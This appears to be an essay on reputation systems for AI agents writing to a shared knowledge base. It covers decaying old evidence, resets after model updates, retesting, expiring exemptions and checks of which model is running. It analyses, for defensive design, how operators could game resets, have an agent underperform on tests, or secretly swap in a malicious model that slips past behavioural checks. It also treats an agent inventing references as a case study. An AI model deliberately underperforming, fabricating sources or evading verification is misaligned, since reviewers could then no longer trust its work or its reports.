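A newer model can be worse at some tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 but did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8 on another puzzle game with less familiar rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for very hard tasks but finds the older and smaller Opus 5.5 better at editing. An operator who moved a knowledge base agent from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 might therefore find that its research improved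 but its prose got worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cooperate more. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the two most competent models were at opposite extremes in sharing information. Contributions in Teo's games neither rose nor fell steadily with model size. Larger models did better in Chen's study, where only the smallest let group membership outweigh a bad record.

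In the results of Tewolde and colleagues, newer models rarely cooperated until something such as a contract made cooperation advantageous. Stronger models may be better at pursuing whatever goal they have, which would make them more sensitive to how well a system sets its incentives. This is a guess, because these studies compared different models under different instructions. None of them followed one deployed agent through a series of updates, which is the evidence a reviewer would most want.

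For now, reviewers can't assume that a new version will behave better or worse than the last one. They need a way to give old evidence less weight.

### Letting old evidence fade

The simplest method reduces the weight of all evidence at a steady rate. If the decay rate is d, evidence that is n rounds old has a weight of

(1 − d)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.01, evidence takes about 69 rounds to lose half its weight, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. ARC Prize dates Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 69 days later. If a round is one day, evidence from Fable 5.1's first day would still have had half its weight when Fable 5.2 came out, and later evidence about Fable 5.1 would have had more. If an operator replaces a model after only 20 rounds, even the oldest evidence about it still has 82% of its weight at that point.

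To see what this does to a score, suppose B writes one entry per round and has done so for a long time. Its record is then worth 100 entries, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With 60 good entries and 40 bad ones, as before, B's Beta score is 0.60. Now B gets its new model and makes no more mistakes. After n rounds its score is

(102 − 40 × 0.99ⁿ) / 103

which reaches 0.9 after 146 rounds. If B's operator replaces the model every 20 rounds, B will have gone through seven more replacements by then.

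Conversely, an agent with a spotless record can keep a high score after it gets worse. If its new model invents references in 30% of its entries, its score stays above 0.9 for an average of 36 rounds, during which it publishes about 11 bad entries.

Faster decay helps in both cases. At a rate of 0.1, B reaches 0.9 after 25 rounds, and the newly unreliable agent falls below 0.9 after two. But the record is then worth only ten entries, even for agents that haven't changed in a year. For an agent that errs in 10% of its entries, the standard error of the estimated error rate rises from about 2 percentage points to 7, so reviewers would often mistake bad luck for a decline.

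### Resetting the record after an update

A partial reset discards old evidence only when something has changed. Suppose the knowledge base uses the slow decay rate and also removes 90% of an agent's record, good and bad, whenever its operator declares an update:

| Method | Rounds until the repaired agent B reaches 0.9 | Rounds until the newly unreliable agent falls below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of 0.01 | 146 | 37 |
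| Decay of 0.1 | 25 | 2 |
| Decay of 0.01 and a 90% reset | 34 | 2 |

The reset reacts almost as quickly as fast decay, and agents that haven't changed keep their long records. Its weakness is that it relies on operators to declare updates.

Agent A's operator could declare an update without changing anything. If A has the same record as B, one reset barely moves its score, because good and bad entries shrink together. But each further reset makes the remaining violations easier to outweigh with clean entries. After two resets in a row, only 1% of the record is left, and 11 clean entries are enough to raise A's score to 0.9. A could then go back to inventing references and repeat the process. This has much the same effect as returning under a new name, except that A keeps its old one.

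Operators of agents with good records have the opposite incentive. They would lose most of a valuable record by declaring an update, so they may change the model without declaring it. Declarations would then come mostly from operators with a bad record to erase.

A safer rule is that declaring an update entitles an agent to a test, and its old violations count for less only if it passes. An agent with a good record would keep its score after an update, so its operator would have less to lose by declaring it, but reviewers would check the agent's first entries after the update more closely. The operator could also pay for each test, which would make empty declarations expensive.

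The reset should also apply mainly to evidence about competence. If A invented sources because its operator rewarded it for promoted entries, a new model trained on the same rewards may learn the same habit. Evidence of bad faith should still count against the operator until the operator can show what caused the bad faith and what has changed.

### What counts as a new version

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that older reputation systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address agents that replace their code or evolve. They propose a scheme that links the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity, with separate reputations for different topics. They have measured how much work the identity checks take in a prototype and simulated the reputation scores under attack, but they haven't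 yet worked out when a low score should lead to punishment.

Tying a record to a model version would miss many of the changes that matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Reducing its reasoning effort from maximum to medium lowered the standard score to 38.6%.

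In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its weights, though part of the gain came from a second attempt at games that had gone badly.

So each record should cover one configuration, meaning the model together with its tools, instructions and settings. But each configuration may then have little history. If something changes every 20 entries, reviewers can estimate a 10% error rate only with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is no better than with fast decay. They can recover some precision by carrying over a small part of the previous configuration's record, as the partial reset does.

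### Retesting after an update

Retesting an agent gives reviewers evidence about its new configuration, so they don't have to guess. A reasonable minimum would be 29 clean entries in a row, the same as when reviewers observe an agent, to rule out a 10% error rate. An agent that writes one entry per round and changes every 20 rounds would never complete that test during its ordinary work, so reviewers would have to test copies of it before the new configuration goes live.

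The test also has to cover the version that people will use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release. If a developer keeps training a model after such a test, the result may no longer describe the released version. A knowledge base can avoid this problem by repeating a few test entries on the day the agent returns.

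Testing only what has changed in an agent takes less work than testing everything again. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 presents alignment risk as a "delta", a change from an earlier assessment. A knowledge base that copied this approach might miss a slow drift. If each of ten updates raised an agent's error rate by one percentage point, every comparison with the previous version could look harmless. An occasional full test would catch the cumulative increase.

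### Exemptions that expire

If B may write "source needed" because it has no search tool, that exemption should end when B gets one. B's operator has little reason to announce the new tool, so the exemption needs an expiry date, which reviewers will have to set.

Suppose a test of B takes c points of effort, an exemption that is no longer justified loses L points per day, and each day there is a small chance h that B becomes able to comply. If the exemption lasts T days, testing uses c/T points per day. B becomes able during that time with a probability of about hT, and halfway through on average, so the unjustified exemption loses about LhT/2 points per day. The total is lowest when

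T = √(2c / hL)

With c at 10, L at 5 and h at 1 in 200, T is about 28 days. If agents improve four times as fast, T falls to about 14 days, so exemptions don't have to shrink in proportion to the pace of progress.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which a person gives an agent authority to act for a fixed period. Once the period ends, the agent can't prove that it has this authority. An exemption could have an end date in the same way.

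When the exemption expires, reviewers should test B before they consider any sanction. If B still has no search tool and nobody has offered it one, they should renew the exemption. In Johnson's protocol, by contrast, an expired quarantine leads straight to the ordinary ladder of sanctions.

### Duties that rise with ability

A system could also base each agent's duty on what it could do in its latest test. Agent C, which sometimes misreads search results, might have to keep its error rate below 10% today and below 5% once a better model makes that feasible. C would then never face a standard it can't meet, and the knowledge base would benefit from each improvement in C.

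But C's operator would have a reason to make C do badly on the test, because a good result brings a stricter duty. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A factory has a similar reason to hold back output if beating this year's target raises next year's. As with the bonus for B's operator, the remedy is to reward improvement, for example by reserving the most valuable entries for agents under the stricter duty.

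Benchmarks are a poor basis for such duties. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it is weak evidence that the model will find the right medical journal. A test used to assign these duties has to involve the task that the norm covers.

Anthropic already applies a related idea to restrictions rather than duties. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. An agent built on Fable may therefore be unable to do a legitimate security task that Mythos would do, but its operator could fix this by getting approval to use Mythos.

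### Checking which model is running

Most of these designs fail if an operator can declare one model and run another. Ramil and colleagues describe how an agent could build a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model. They argue that earlier identity schemes would not detect the switch because they record the model only as a label that an outside party has vouched for.

Ramil and colleagues' design starts with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. A hash of the model's weights identifies the declared model but can't show that this model is producing the answers, so a second check compares the agent's behaviour with what the declared model should do. They prove that the combined checks detect tampering under stated assumptions. They leave out secure hardware, which could give more direct evidence of the program a machine is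 running, because they want the design to work on ordinary computers.

The behavioural check works best when the replacement model behaves very differently from the original. A replacement that invents a reference in only one entry in 200 has a 61% chance of getting through 100 checked entries without a mistake (0.995¹⁰⁰). Comparing hashes of the weights might also miss a swap between Fable and Mythos, which could share a hash because they are the same underlying model. Outsiders can't compute a hash at all if the developer keeps the weights private.

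For those models, the hosting company could sign each answer with the name of the version that wrote it. A knowledge base could easily check the signature, but the method requires trust in the company and doesn't cover the operator's own tools and instructions.

Honest changes can also set off a behavioural check. If B's operator installs a search tool and forgets to declare it, B's references will suddenly improve and its behaviour will no longer match its file. When reviewers find a mismatch, they should retest the agent, and consider a sanction only if the operator concealed the change to keep a good record or an exemption.
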